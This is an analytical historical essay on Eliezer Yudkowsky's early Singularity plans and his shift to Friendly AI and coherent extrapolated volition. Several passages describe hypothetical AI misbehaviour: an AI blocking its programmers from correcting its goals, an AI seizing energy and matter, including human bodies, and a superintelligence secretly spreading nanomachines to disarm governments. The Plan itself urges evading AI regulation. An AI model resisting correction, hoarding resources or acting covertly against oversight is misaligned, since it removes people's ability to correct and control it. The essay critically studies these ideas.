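On 28 April 1999, Yudkowsky decided that he could plan the whole route to the Singularity, and on 1 January 2000 he published *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000). He defined success as the existence of at least one mind beyond the human level with enough power to prevent catastrophe, and failure as any event that destroyed all intelligent life in the solar system. A war that killed billions would "probably count as at least a partial failure".

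The danger he had in mind was nanotechnology, by which he meant machines that build things molecule by molecule and can make copies of themselves. The argument has four steps:

1. The present situation can't last. Sooner or later, people will build either a weapon that destroys them or a mind that surpasses them.
2. Nanotechnology is likely to arrive first and lead to war. Powerful organizations would rush to develop its military uses and try to keep it from everyone else, then use it for blackmail or attack. He thought that nuclear weapons have built-in limitations that make nuclear war unlikely, and that nanoweapons lack them.
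3. Delay doesn't remove the danger. A later generation would face the same choice, and a ban would only drive the work into secret programmes.
4. A superintelligence could remove it. Yudkowsky expected a successful AI to develop nanotechnology of its own within days and release tiny machines that would multiply quietly until they could disable nuclear weapons and stop riots.

To set a deadline, he estimated when each technology would arrive if progress continued at its current rate without help from the others. As in his argument with den Otter, he put AI at 2020 and uploading at 2040. He had given nanotechnology even odds of arriving by 2012, but moved the date to 2010 or earlier after reports of breakthroughs and large investments. On these estimates, nanotechnology would arrive about ten years before AI. He believed that money and talent could close a ten-year gap for AI, but not a thirty-year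 gap for uploading. He therefore set a target of 2010 for a seed AI, a program that redesigns itself repeatedly until it passes human ability, though he would have preferred 2005.

He had been even more pessimistic in early 1999. In a message quoted in *Is rushing friendly AI our best hope of preventing grey goo*, a satirical essay on this argument, he gave humanity at most a 30% chance of survival. Unless something changed, he expected a nanotechnological war to come before a seed AI. He put the war before 2015, and at the earliest in 2003, while his most realistic date for the AI was 2020 and his most optimistic was 2006.

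In the Plan he called his method "navigation", which meant estimating how each action would change the probability of each possible future, weighting the futures by their value, and choosing the action with the highest total. In his example, one action gives a 30% probability of nanotechnological war and a 50% probability of a Singularity, while another gives 20% and 45%.

He didn't work the example through. The first action leaves 20% for futures in which neither has happened yet, and the second leaves 35%. By his first step, these undecided futures must eventually go one way or the other. If a proportion *u* of them end in a Singularity, the first action has a total chance of a Singularity of 50% + 20% × *u*, and the second has 45% + 35% × *u*. The second is therefore better whenever *u* is above one third. If *u* is 30%, the figure he had given for humanity's survival, the two actions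 nearly tie, at 56% and 55.5%.

The claim that history must end in one of two ways is therefore no reason to hurry. Waiting does harm only if it makes the bad ending more likely, and Yudkowsky needed his dates to show that it would.

### An industry, a crusade and a quiet launch

Yudkowsky thought that a real mind was too complex for any one project with a realistic budget. He wanted volunteers around the world to build the core of the AI as open-source software, which anyone may read, use and improve, as volunteers had done with Linux. Businesses would do much of the rest for profit. He proposed tools to help programmers find bugs and write software more cheaply, rather than artificial experts, which AI companies had a long history of promising and failing to deliver. A program that understands source code is useful to a bank and is also a step towards a program that can rewrite itself.

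The first products would be a new programming language, Flare, and a basic AI architecture, Aicore. He hoped to start a "gold rush" in AI within four years, which left six years for the rest of the programme.

He guessed that a Singularity Institute would need about $100,000 to begin and $300,000 to be sure of lasting three years. With $100 million to $1 billion, it "should definitely be able to make it". He planned to raise the larger sums in Silicon Valley, where he wanted the Singularity to become every technology millionaire's charity of choice, a "Silicon Crusade". He expected articles and websites to bring in the people he needed, perhaps one useful recruit for every thousand readers.

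The Plan treats the general public mostly as a risk. If Singularitarians could reach the Singularity without it becoming a public-policy issue, he wrote, "I think maybe we should". Articles for newcomers were to leave out the most shocking parts, but writers must never say anything they didn't believe, or anything that would look like a lie to a reader who later learned the whole story. He also wrote that Singularitarians should fight attempts to regulate AI and, if they lost, evade the rules. They could keep copies of their work abroad, move the project to Australia or China, or go underground and write the code anonymously.

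Yudkowsky had once meant to run the finished AI on idle computers all over the world. In *The next 100 months*, Yudkowsky (1999) imagined the Institute doing this in July 2007, on a day when people donated their spare computing power to charity. The organizers would all be Singularitarians, and the press release would be full of technobabble. By the time he finished the Plan, he had dropped this idea because it would be a tempting target for regulators and protesters, and he intended to quietly rent a supercomputer instead.

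Yudkowsky's nightmare was a board of funders who had thought the Singularity sounded cool, but who panicked when the AI was ready and demanded unworkable safety rules like those in Isaac Asimov's robot stories. He therefore wanted the engineers to make the final decisions, not the board, a vote of Singularitarians or even a plebiscite of the whole planet. If the board interfered, the staff could take the open-source code and start another institute. This would protect the project from a timid board, but nobody outside the project could stop engineers who were making a mistake. Yudkowsky accepted that they might make one, but thought that turning the decision into a political question would be worse.

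The last step of the Plan also resembles what he feared from other people. A small group gets nanotechnology before anyone else, keeps it secret and uses it to disarm every government on Earth. This would be a rescue instead of a conquest because a superintelligence would be in charge. The outcome therefore depends on what the superintelligence wants, which the Plan discusses far less than software patents.

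### The Institute drops most of the Plan

On 27 July 2000, Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian Atkins and Sabine Stoeckel (later Atkins), according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. The institute, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), says in its own history that the founders aimed to accelerate progress towards smarter-than-human AI. In its tax filings, it stated that its purpose was to create "a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence".

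By September, Yudkowsky had declared large parts of the Plan obsolete. In a note added to the Plan, he wrote that the Institute did not intend to develop its AI as open source and might not need an AI industry. A private research team would write the seed AI in three stages. He kept the old strategy as a fallback in case the problem turned out harder than he now expected.

The note kept the race with nanotechnology but reversed his view that no single project could write a mind. That view had been the reason for the industry, the volunteers and much of the publicity. As evidence, he cited a better understanding of seed AI, set out in a new version of his design document. The change also weakened his safeguard against the board, because the staff's freedom to leave had depended on everybody having the code.

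*Is rushing friendly AI our best hope of preventing grey goo* also quotes the Institute's forecast from that October, that its AI would pass the human level between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. The Institute called this only a guess that depended heavily on funding. When it gained tax-exempt status the following spring, Yudkowsky's notice in Foresight Institute's *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status* still gave the Institute's long-term purpose as implementing the Singularity directly. Work on Flare began in July 2001, and the Institute cancelled it in 2003.

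### Who counted as a Singularitarian

Yudkowsky (2000) published *The Singularitarian Principles* on the same day as the Plan, to say who the Plan's supporters were. It lists nine principles, and he revised his commentary on them until April 2001. Four of the principles define a Singularitarian. They are the ones that survived from an earlier draft, in which he had tried to make every principle exact enough to apply even to an AI that wanted the Singularity. The other five describe what most Singularitarians believe, and a person could reject some of them and still be a Singularitarian.

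The first principle, Singularity, concerns the event itself, and members could disagree about what it would be like. Yudkowsky thought that someone who expected only very fast economic growth should divide their efforts in about the same way as someone who expected every human to become a god. That is doubtful, because the size of the expected benefit affects how much risk is worth taking. A person who expects an end to poverty has less reason to risk human extinction than a person who expects eternal life for everyone.

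Yudkowsky's principle of activism changed the meaning of Mark Plus's word "Singularitarian" from someone who believes in the idea of the Singularity to "one who acts to increase the chance of a Singularity". Yudkowsky treated activism as a matter of degree. Someone who helps when an opportunity comes up scores 25%, someone who looks for opportunities scores 50%, and someone who plans and creates them scores 80%. He allowed that many members might have nothing to do yet but wait, as long as they were willing to act.

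The principle of Ultratechnology holds that the Singularity is a natural event that people would cause with technology. "If you do it by chanting a spell, it's magic", Yudkowsky wrote, whereas Singularitarians press buttons. A Singularitarian could privately believe that the Singularity would set off the biblical Armageddon, as long as the belief didn't affect the engineering. The principle also rules out the idea that the Singularity is destined, because people have to make it happen and can fail.

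Globalism excludes a private Singularity. Yudkowsky compared the term "Singularitarian" with "libertarian", which describes someone who wants liberty for a whole society, possibly for selfish reasons. Someone who wants liberty only for himself might as well favour a dictatorship with himself as dictator. Similarly, a person who hopes to be the first upload and leave everyone else behind may be trying to cause a Singularity, but isn't a Singularitarian.

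A Singularitarian must be willing to share the fate of the rest of humanity. Singularitarians may be motivated by the prospect of godhood if they believe it is open to everyone. Those who think that the first group to build an AI will control the universe must be willing to let another Singularitarian build it. Den Otter meets neither condition, since he wanted to be in the first wave and regarded any other superintelligent being as a threat. He could still have accepted nearly all the reasons for hurrying to reach the Singularity.

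### Heaven, or something worth dying for

Apotheosis, the first of the descriptive principles, is the hope that every human being can go on growing in mind and strength without limit. Yudkowsky included in it the end of child abuse, poverty, old age and death. He wrote that he could look any suffering person in the eye because he was working to end all of these. He called Apotheosis a hope, not a promise, and refused to hope for an Apotheosis that conflicted with "the ultimate good", if such a thing existed.

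Solidarity is the claim that the Singularity can be a common goal for the whole species. Yudkowsky argued that no intelligent species can remain at the human level forever, because someone will eventually enhance a brain or write an AI despite any safeguards. In his view, people can choose only whether the superweapon or the superintelligence comes first, and a superintelligence can at least have a conscience. He argued that delay would not change these options but would mean that many people then alive died of old age, and he wanted to keep his four grandparents, who were all still living.

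He reasoned that if other species had gone through the same stage, some should by now have spread across the galaxy, yet the sky looks empty. He admitted that he couldn't think of any outcome, from complete success to complete failure, that fitted this. He still believed that humanity's best chance was to create the Singularity as fast as possible.

He also asked what would follow if people somehow *knew* that any superintelligence would exterminate them, Singularitarians included. He called this the "Shiva-Singularity", after the Hindu god of destruction, and thought that all of humanity might still share it as a goal. He considered dying in the creation of something better "significantly less pointless than dying of old age or nanowar". He found the Shiva-Singularity much less attractive than Apotheosis, and said that sometimes even the best available action isn't good.

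The comparison works only for nanotechnological war. If a war is certain to kill everyone, a superintelligence that also kills everyone at least leaves something behind. Old age, by contrast, kills people one at a time and leaves their children alive, so a species whose members all die of it can last for millions of years, and its members may find that worthwhile. The argument also depends on the assumption that the superintelligence would be better than what it replaced. Yudkowsky held that intelligence is "the essence of morality", but someone who doesn't believe this has no reason to think that an intelligent machine would make up for the loss of everyone else.

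That belief is the principle of Intelligence. Every generation, he argued, discovers arguments that prove its predecessors wrong and that they would never have understood. He thought there must be at least as many left to find as he had already found, so the best guide to what matters is a better mind. This is the spirit of Externalism in a form that an ordinary transhumanist could accept. It also gave him a safeguard against fanaticism, since a fanatic who puts "That's stupid" ahead of every ideology, including his own, is less likely to do stupid things.

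Independence means treating the Singularity as a personal goal that you would keep pursuing even if every other Singularitarian died. Suppose Alice gives Bob a million dollars for his plan, and Bob hires Carol to write an AI. Yudkowsky said Bob owes Alice no gratitude and Carol owes Bob no obedience, because each is using the others to reach the same goal. He conceded that this might be mostly his own philosophy, and that nobody knew how well it would work in practice.

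Members could therefore want the Singularity for quite different reasons. An altruist could join to end suffering, an egoist to live forever, a religious believer to bring on the last days, and somebody else out of curiosity. They could still work together because they agreed on the next step, which was to build a seed AI before the war.

This kind of alliance can last as long as nobody has to choose the AI's goals. Under Externalism nobody did, since the AI was supposed to discover the right goals for itself. But if the programmers must choose them, a member who wants endless life for everyone and a member who would accept the Shiva-Singularity need different AIs, and different amounts of testing before anyone switches the AI on.

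### Why not suppress nanotechnology instead?

Yudkowsky opposed holding nanotechnology back, although that was the obvious response to the threat that it would kill everyone. His last principle, Nonsuppression, rules it out. He gave four reasons for his opposition.

He began with the prisoner's dilemma, the problem in game theory in which two people each do better by betraying the other, but both end up worse off if both betray. For every transhumanist who loves AI and fears nanotechnology, he argued, there is probably one who loves nanotechnology and fears AI. If they sabotage each other, they leave the future to less thoughtful people. But a prisoner's dilemma requires both sides to prefer mutual restraint to mutual sabotage. Someone who believes that the other side's technology will exterminate humanity doesn't have that preference, because restraint would let the other side build it.

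The practical reason was that a ban in the Western democracies would leave the technology to rogue states and terrorists. He favoured stopping dangerous technologies from spreading, as governments try to do with nuclear weapons, and objected only to stopping their development. The distinction is reasonable if a rival is close behind, but less convincing if the technology needs many years of expensive research that no rogue state is doing.

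He also warned that stirring up fear of nanotechnology was like dropping a match in a fireworks factory, because the fear would spread to other technologies. A politician who agrees to regulate nanotechnology will soon want to regulate AI and brain enhancement too. This is a good tactical argument for people who have already decided that AI should go fast, but it won't move anyone who would be glad to see both AI and nanotechnology go slower.

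Yudkowsky's fourth reason was ethical. He argued that people so often fail to reach the ends they use to justify their means that they shouldn't trust themselves to suppress other people's work. He asked how he could know that AI wouldn't need hardware that only nanotechnology research would provide. This is the most appealing of the four reasons, but it also counts against his own project. If he couldn't trust his judgement enough to delay a laboratory's work, it is hard to see how he could trust it enough to release self-copying machines across the planet without telling anyone.

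### How the race turned out

Nobody had built the feared machines by 2010 or 2015, and there was no nanotechnological war. The AI didn't arrive on the Plan's schedule either. Ben Garfinkel (2022), in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, counts both predictions as clear failures. In 1999, Yudkowsky had guessed that nanotechnology would come "no later than 2010". Garfinkel chose the examples to show overconfidence, and says a fuller survey would reflect better on Yudkowsky. He also notes that Yudkowsky was only about twenty at the time and has since disowned his early work.

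Survivors can't learn much from having survived, because nobody is left to record an extinction forecast that comes true. But this forecast failed at an earlier step. Nanoweapons never arrived, so there is still no evidence about whether they would lead to war.

Yudkowsky's own rule was that navigation is the wrong method if small changes in the assumptions alter the advice. His date for nanotechnology shifted. He started from 2015, which the engineer Eric Drexler had predicted in 1995, moved the date to 2012 and then to 2010, and in one passage of the Plan feared that the deadline might be nearer 2005. If he had moved the date equally far the other way, to about 2025, nanotechnology would have come after his date for AI, and there would have been no need to speed AI up.

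The dates also leave out how nanotechnology could speed up the development of AI. In case nanotechnology came first, Yudkowsky suggested designing a crude seed AI in advance, to run on the enormously fast computers that nanotechnology would make possible. He thought these computers might be among its first products, so the Singularity could follow quite soon, perhaps before a war. The risk would depend heavily on the length of the gap. Suppose the chance of a fatal war is 20% in each year after nanotechnology arrives. The total risk is about 11% if the AI comes six months later, and 89% if it comes ten years later. Yudkowsky expected a "rapid descent" into war, but admitted that he found it hard to picture the details.

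The argument also depends on how likely the superintelligence is to treat people well. In a simple model, each year there is a small fixed chance *a* that someone creates a superintelligence and a small fixed chance *d* that humanity destroys itself. The chance that the superintelligence comes first is about *a*/(*a* + *d*). The table uses made-up figures and adds a column for the chance that the superintelligence treats people well.

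| Policy | *a* | *d* | Superintelligence comes first | It treats people well | Good outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change nothing | 2% | 2% | 50% | 90% | 45% |
| Double the pace of AI, with the same care | 4% | 2% | 67% | 90% | 60% |
| Double the pace of AI, with less care | 4% | 2% | 67% | 60% | 40% |
| Halve the danger from weapons | 2% | 1% | 67% | 90% | 60% |

Making the weapons half as dangerous helps exactly as much as developing AI twice as fast. Speeding up AI alone is therefore right only if people can do little about the weapons, as Nonsuppression claims. Bostrom's differential technological development, proposed two years later, allows for both reducing the danger and speeding up AI.

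The third row is more damaging. Hurrying makes things worse if it leads people to take too little care, and the Plan doesn't account for this. "I don't think we can afford to be picky, at all," Yudkowsky wrote about the kind of Singularity people would get. That follows if every superintelligence would do what is right, or if the alternative is certain death. But he had given humanity up to a 30% chance of surviving, and he soon came to doubt that every superintelligence would do what is right. MIRI now calls for a complete stop to AI development until someone solves the problem of aligning it.

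### What followers took from it

Gordon Worley edited the *Singularitarian FAQ* for transhumanists who were new to the cause. He kept Yudkowsky's activist definition and recommended the Principles, joking that Singularitarians had these qualities "or should, anyway". He also kept the policy of looking for useful people instead of a mass following, and hoped the FAQ would reach someone who would help write the seed AI instead of dying as "a starving artist in some gutter".

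The reason for the hurry had changed. The Plan set its deadline by the danger of self-copying nanotechnology, whereas Worley wanted speed because the Singularity would save millions of people from "an empty death". He mentions "grey goo", runaway nanotechnology that turns everything into copies of itself, but classes it among the "minor concerns" that any serious project would easily avoid. He was more worried about an evil AI that would take all matter and energy for itself. His defences against that were Friendly AI and, after the Singularity, the Sysop, the ruling AI that Yudkowsky had offered den Otter.

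Without the weapons race, this is a much weaker case for haste. More people would die of old age during a delay, but a botched AI threatens the whole species. Worley thought that an AI built at the time of writing would very probably go wrong, but he still rejected delay and wanted the Singularity "as soon as possible and as safely as possible".

He thought these aims were compatible because the same research would bring the Singularity closer and make it safer. That may be true of some research, but a team can learn to make an AI more capable without learning to make it kinder, and then the team has to choose between the two aims. Worley expected Friendly AI to reduce the danger significantly within a few years, so he didn't think the choice would arise.

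Worley also called the Singularity inevitable, which fits badly with Yudkowsky's insistence that it was not destiny and with Worley's own answers. He put the date at 2030 or earlier, and reported that most Singularitarians would take its absence after that as a sign that some disaster had probably prevented it. He sensibly concluded from inevitability that people should concentrate on making the Singularity safe instead of on making it happen. He similarly advised readers who were frightened by the whole idea to help develop safe versions of the technologies instead of trying to block the work, so that those who want to live without the Singularity can.

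## How Yudkowsky gave up Externalism for Friendly AI

Worley relied on Friendly AI, an AI designed to be and remain benevolent, to make a fast Singularity safe. Yudkowsky had first thought of it as a backup, in case a superintelligence looked for the objective morality of his Externalism and found none. Over the next few years it became his whole plan. He later concluded that nobody knew how to carry it out, and by 2025 he was asking governments to stop anyone from building a superintelligence.

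### A fallback for a meaningless universe

In *Frequently Asked Questions About the Meaning of Life*, which he updated in 2000, Yudkowsky (1999) wrote that humanity's role in the cosmos is "to become or create our successors". He expected people to be able to modify their own brains within a couple of decades. The first enhanced minds might then create better ones in only months or days, and he wrote that "Whatever the ultimate ends of existence, we might live to see them."

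Years later, in *What does Eliezer Yudkowsky think of the meaning of life now?*, a reader asked what Yudkowsky believed now that the Singularity terrified him. The reader took his old answer to be that the Singularity *is* the meaning of life. In his more guarded opening, Yudkowsky says that people should make the minds that come next, and he leaves the ultimate ends open.

Yudkowsky was already hedging when the FAQ was new. In March 1999 he stopped tying his AI design to objective morality, and by September 2000 he accepted giving the AI default goals in case it found no such morality. In the commentary on his Singularitarian Principles, which he revised until April 2001, he wrote that Friendly AI had made things "more complicated".

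Yudkowsky's Interim logic, his argument for creating a superintelligence to find out what is right, assumed that any superintelligence would do. Once programmers had to supply the goals, only some superintelligences were worth building, and it mattered who built one first.

### Goals as guesses

The Singularity Institute published the full design on 15 June 2001. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, defined Friendly AI by its behaviour: the machine benefits people and doesn't harm them, however far its abilities grow. The short summary he usually gave was "the elimination of involuntary pain, death, coercion, and stupidity". (Ben Goertzel, later a critic of the Institute, supplied an enthusiastic endorsement.)

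Much of the book is about how to correct such a machine. Suppose an AI has three goals, and its programmers decide that the third was a mistake. If the AI regards its goals as correct by definition, it compares a future in which it works towards all three with one in which it works towards only two. Judged by its current goals, the first future is better, so it will stop the programmers from making the change.

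Yudkowsky's remedy was to have the AI treat its goals as guesses about something outside itself, an approach he called "external reference semantics". An AI that isn't sure it has the right goals can gain from being corrected.

In his worked example, the AI is 90% sure that some action is Friendly. This means that out of 100,000 possible worlds, the action is Friendly in 90,000. In those worlds, the AI expects the programmers to approve the action in 72,000, condemn it by mistake in 9, and say nothing in the rest. In the 10,000 worlds where the action is unFriendly, it expects them to condemn it in 9,000, approve it by mistake in 100, and say nothing in 900. If the programmers then condemn the action, only 9,009 worlds are left, and the action is unFriendly in 9,000 of them. The AI therefore goes from 90% sure that the action is Friendly to 99.9% sure that it is unFriendly. If the programmers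 say nothing, the AI's confidence that the action is Friendly rises only slightly, to about 95%, because it expects them to comment more often on unFriendly actions.

The figures come out this way because the AI believes its programmers are nearly always right about Friendliness, and it believes this because they typed it in. Yudkowsky admitted this is circular. If the AI began to suspect that its programmers were lying or deluded about everything, nothing more they typed could reassure it.

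He tried to deal with this by having the AI trace its purpose back to its causes. If human moral thinking is worthless, so is everything the AI got from it, including any reason to rebel. Anyone who wants a source of morality outside humanity, he wrote, will "have to explain where it comes from". An AI that concluded human moral thinking was worthless would have no reason to do anything, and he hoped an instruction given in advance would make it shut down quietly. The argument removes the AI's motive for rebellion without giving it a new reason to trust people.

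Much of Externalism survives in this design. Externalism's second rule was that nobody knows what is moral, so any statement about morality is a guess, and a Friendly AI treats its goals as guesses too. Yudkowsky also still thought that objective morality "could be a fact", and wanted the AI to cope whether or not it was. He said of objective morality, "I'll take that if I can get it", but he planned to keep the AI stable by having it judge and correct its own parts.

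The guesses, however, were now mainly about human beings. Yudkowsky divided a person into three layers: the mental equipment that all healthy humans share, the strength of each trait, which varies along a bell curve, and the beliefs and memories that make up a personality. He thought the AI should base its values on the first two layers, so that its programmers' personal opinions would not affect them. He argued that everybody's selfish wishes cancel out when added together, because each person wants somebody different to come first, while altruistic wishes point the same way and reinforce one another, like the light in a laser.

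Shared prejudices would reinforce one another too. If nearly everyone cares little about animals, for instance, combining people's values doesn't cancel the indifference. An Externalist would still want to know whether the indifference is right.

### One operating system for the solar system

Yudkowsky called the AI he hoped for a "Transition Guide", because it would take humanity through the Singularity. He expected it to set up a Sysop, the ruling AI for the solar system that he had offered den Otter.

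His argument starts from *Diaspora*, a novel by Greg Egan in which uploaded people live in many independent computer societies called polises. He imagined each new superintelligence founding its own polis. If attack is stronger than defence, an aggressor will eventually appear and swallow everyone it can reach. He compared this to flipping through a deck of cards until you reach the ace of spades. If defence is stronger, nobody can rescue the victims of a "hell polis", whose rulers create conscious beings and torture them.

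Suppose that 2% of new superintelligences are aggressors. The chance that none has appeared is 98% after the first superintelligence, 49% after 35 and 13% after a hundred. If each new AI carries an independent risk, a good Sysop would greatly improve the odds by preventing any more after the first. But everything would then depend on the first one, since no other would exist to resist it.

Yudkowsky imagined that the Sysop would develop nanotechnology, spread its machines across the Earth, and let each person either upload and receive a six-billionth of the solar system or stay on "Old Earth". People could do as they liked with their own matter, but if they tried to turn it into something like a laser aimed at someone else's house, the Sysop would refuse, as a computer refuses an illegal operation.

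He insisted that programmers should not build any of this into a Friendly AI, which would choose a Sysop only if the facts favoured one. If someone showed that the ace of spades and the hell polis were not real dangers, or that a Sysop wouldn't help, he would no longer have a reason to expect one. He had earlier told den Otter to compare the Sysop with certain death, so this was a considerable concession.

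He also accepted a little delay. He wanted an AI that normally made a thousand improvements to itself in a day to stop improving and call its programmers once it had made 50,000 that nobody had checked. The idea of holding an AI at that stage still made him "dreadfully, dreadfully nervous". He still opposed regulation and relinquishment and wanted AI before nanotechnology, because success with AI would do more to make nanotechnology safer than success with nanotechnology would do for AI.

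### What humanity would want

Three years later, in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) rewrote the part of the theory about what the AI is for. He begins with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside, when it is in box B. Yudkowsky says that Fred's decision is for A but his *volition* is for B, and that handing him A doesn't help him.

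Harder cases need more guesswork. In one, Fred decides to murder Steve and says Steve is a danger to others. In fact he hates Steve, but he sincerely hopes to become someone who hates nobody. The person Fred wants to be would look back on the murder with horror, so his volition doesn't include it.

Coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, applies this to everyone at once. The AI works out what people would want if they had more knowledge, could think faster, had grown up further together and were "more the people we wished we were". It acts only where those wishes agree. In the first version of the proposal, agreement depends on how strong and clear a wish is as well as how many people share it, so a weak and muddled preference held by 60% of people can lose to a strong, clear one held by 10%.

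Forbidding something also takes less agreement than requiring it. Suppose our distant descendants would probably attach huge value to cheesecake, for reasons we can't understand. Yudkowsky thought this would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but a good reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes.

Within two days of writing these rules, he decided that they belonged to a possible future society and not necessarily to the program that starts it. The first program only has to determine what program humanity would like to run, and might then replace itself with something quite different. He added that he might scrap the whole idea in 2005.

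This is why Yudkowsky refused to include a bill of rights. A correspondent, Christian Rovner, worried that the majority might coerce people who had done nothing wrong. Yudkowsky answered that an AI can find an inalienable right only in somebody's mind, and that if he wrote down ten rights himself he would get at least three wrong. He conceded that if 80% of people turned out to be selfish even after extrapolation, they might permit anyone to create innocent minds and torture them, or take the vote away from the other 20%.

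His safeguard was a possible "Last Judge", a person who would look at the predicted result and either approve it or have the AI switched off. If the first definition of what humanity wants gave an unacceptable result, the programmers might try another, but he would allow them only about three attempts, because if they went through sixteen they would be choosing the result themselves.

Yudkowsky was sure that something about even a good future would horrify us, as America in 2000 would have horrified most Americans of 1800. The Last Judge therefore has the hard job of telling a moral advance that looks monstrous from something that is monstrous, using the kind of unimproved judgement that CEV is supposed to improve on.

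Yudkowsky thought that people would enjoy arguing about all this far too much. He wrote that the hard part was giving a self-improving machine any lasting goal that wouldn't automatically wipe out humanity. An AI trained to make people smile, for example, might fill the solar system with tiny smiley faces. He had banned philosophy from the Singularitarian list in 1999. On his current mailing list, he now charged for speculation about what CEV would produce. Paying the Institute $10 bought 48 hours of it, and $1,000 bought a pass until the Singularity.

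### How far this is from Externalism

For an Externalist, the right answer exists whether or not there are any people, while in CEV it lies in what people would come to want. CEV could still find the Externalist's answer. Yudkowsky pointed out that if a moral argument is so clear that every open-minded human must accept it, the extrapolated humans will accept it too. The AI would miss only a moral truth that people would reject however much they learned. Externalism's third rule was that morality is probably as strange as quantum physics, but physicists came to accept quantum physics, so strangeness alone wouldn't stop people from accepting a moral truth.

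The two doctrines differ most over what would motivate the machine. In 1998 Yudkowsky expected a superintelligence to do what is right because it could recognize what is right. In 2004 he expected it to follow humanity's volition only if its builders worked out how to give it that goal. He had come to share Bostrom's 1998 view that people would have to build in the motive, though he wanted to build in a method for finding values instead of a list of them.

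There may also be no answer to find. That possibility dropped out of the calculation under the Interim logic, so nobody needed a plan for it. With CEV, the AI may discover that humanity doesn't want anything coherent, in which case Yudkowsky wanted it to fail "visibly and safely" and leave people no worse off. This is the biggest practical improvement of the three, because being wrong about the philosophy no longer has to kill anyone. But it depends on a machine that can recognize an incoherent answer and stop, which is another engineering problem.

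### How he remembered it

In September 2008, Yudkowsky told the story of his mistake in a series of blog posts. He called his earlier selves "Eliezer1997", "Eliezer2000" and so on, and harshly criticized all of them.

In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, Yudkowsky restated his old argument and explained what he now thought was wrong with it. He had assumed that when people call something "right", they mean that an argument for it could compel any mind. So when someone said that a superintelligence might wipe out humanity, he replied that either this was the right thing to do, or nothing was right and the objection had no force. He had overlooked the possibility that killing everyone would be wrong and the superintelligence wouldn't care.

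He also recalled linking morality to two other mysteries, consciousness and the existence of the universe. He had thought that all three were beyond human minds and probably involved unknown physics, perhaps including time travel. This had seemed a good reason to build a better mind. In 2008 he described this reasoning as making clever plans around a hole in his own understanding.

The doubt that led Yudkowsky to abandon the argument looked trivial at first. In *That Tiny Note of Discord*, he remembers wondering in 2000 whether some people would prefer an AI not to kill them even if life is meaningless. He thought of Brian Atkins, who was funding the Institute and would presumably rather live. Taking Atkins's money for a project that ignored this wish seemed dishonourable to Yudkowsky, so he set out to design a backup morality.

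Yudkowsky gives two reasons why such a small fix led him to give up Externalism. First, to program a morality into a machine, he had to work out in detail what a morality consists of instead of leaving that to the superintelligence. Second, the backup gave him another plan to rely on if he was wrong. In *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth*, he says that he could now admit a 10% chance of having been wrong, and later 20%, without feeling that the world's only hope was gone.

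A further reason lies in the argument itself. The Interim logic gave every outcome a value of zero if nothing has objective value, so the probability of that case didn't matter. Caring about Atkins means that some outcomes have nonzero value even then. In the earlier made-up example, a successful launch is worth 100 and leaving the world alone is worth 10 if anything has objective value, which has probability *p*. Suppose that if nothing does, a launch without a backup kills everyone, which is worth −50, and leaving the world alone is worth 0. Launching is then worth 100*p* − 50(1 − *p*), and leaving the world alone is worth 10*p*. Launching is better only when *p* is above about 36%, whereas under the Interim logic it was better for any *p* above zero.

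Yudkowsky dates the final break to a later idea, which he describes in *My Naturalistic Awakening*. While writing a science-fiction story, he invented a physical effect that forces a particular outcome. He noticed that this effect, like natural selection and human intelligence, restricts the future to a narrow range of outcomes, and that it does so without wanting anything or judging whether the outcome is good. He concluded that a powerful machine would steer the world towards whatever goal its design contained, however pointless.

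He then saw that his old design would have turned everything within reach into "computers without programs to run, stored energy without a use". The messages of February 1999 help to explain why. An AI that doesn't know its goal can still reason that energy and computing power would help with almost any goal, so it collects them. If it never finds out its goal, it never stops collecting, and human bodies contain matter it could use.

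### What the old posts show

Yudkowsky warned that he wasn't sure of the order of events, "let alone what year". In *Yudkowsky's Coming of Age*, Yudkowsky and Ruby put the last step in 2003. A commenter who had been following him remembered the change happening about a year earlier than he described, and recalled feeling intense relief when *Creating Friendly AI* came out.

His writing from the time supports the outline but not every detail. The small doubt predated 2000. Fabulich had raised much the same objection in March 1999, with his example of an AI that breaks him down for spare parts, and Bostrom had proposed sparing humans as a "moral insurance policy" in December 1998. The backup appears in the exchange with den Otter in March 2000, four months before the Institute existed. Concern for Atkins may have made Yudkowsky take the problem seriously, but it probably didn't give him the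 idea.

In 2008 he also wrote that he had once seen progress towards superintelligence as free of any "hint of danger". This is unfair to his younger self, who knew about the danger to people but denied that it was a reason not to go ahead. He had told the Extropians that superintelligences might flatten anything in their way, and he was willing to assume only a 50% chance that an AI would let humans survive.

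In his 2001 book, Yudkowsky said openly that he had spent "at least one or two years" relying entirely on the possibility of objective morality and had since been forced out of that position. The 2008 posts are therefore also a little unfair in suggesting that he hadn't yet admitted any important mistake. He didn't mention Atkins there and gave a different reason, which was that he had realized a machine might be able to find even an objective morality only if its programmers gave it something to start from. Having accepted that, he could consider what would be worth doing if there were no objective morality at all.

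Yudkowsky remembers his strategy accurately. In 2001 he no longer believed that any superintelligence would be good enough, but he still wanted to start coding as soon as the money arrived, and he defended this with the same arguments against regulation as before. In 2008 he said he should have stopped and rethought everything that depended on the old belief.

### Was the first view closer to right?

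By 2008 Yudkowsky also had a new account of what morality is. In *Morality as Fixed Computation*, he imagines an AI whose goal is to satisfy its programmer's desires. If the programmer wants something scarce, the AI can score higher by changing the programmer to crave something plentiful, such as iron atoms. He compares this AI to a calculator that, when you type 2 + 3, works out what it is about to display, so any answer it gives is correct, whereas an ordinary calculator works out 2 + 3 and can get it wrong.

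He thought that human morality resembles the ordinary calculator. When people ask what they should do, they are asking a fixed question, roughly how to keep one another safe, have more fun and control their own lives, along with about a thousand other things. Nobody can write the question out in full. Because the question is fixed, this view rules out his definition of January 1999, by which morality is whatever superintelligences choose. That definition resembles the broken calculator. As under Externalism, everyone can be mistaken about what is right. But an alien that asks a different question isn't mistaken when it ignores ours.

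One commenter answered that philosophers would still call this moral relativism, because nothing outside two rival questions can show that one is better. Another agreed and said that transhumanists ought to hope objective moral truths exist. This commenter argued that without serious ethical guidance, people will stay exactly where they are, and transhumanism is "a failure from the start".

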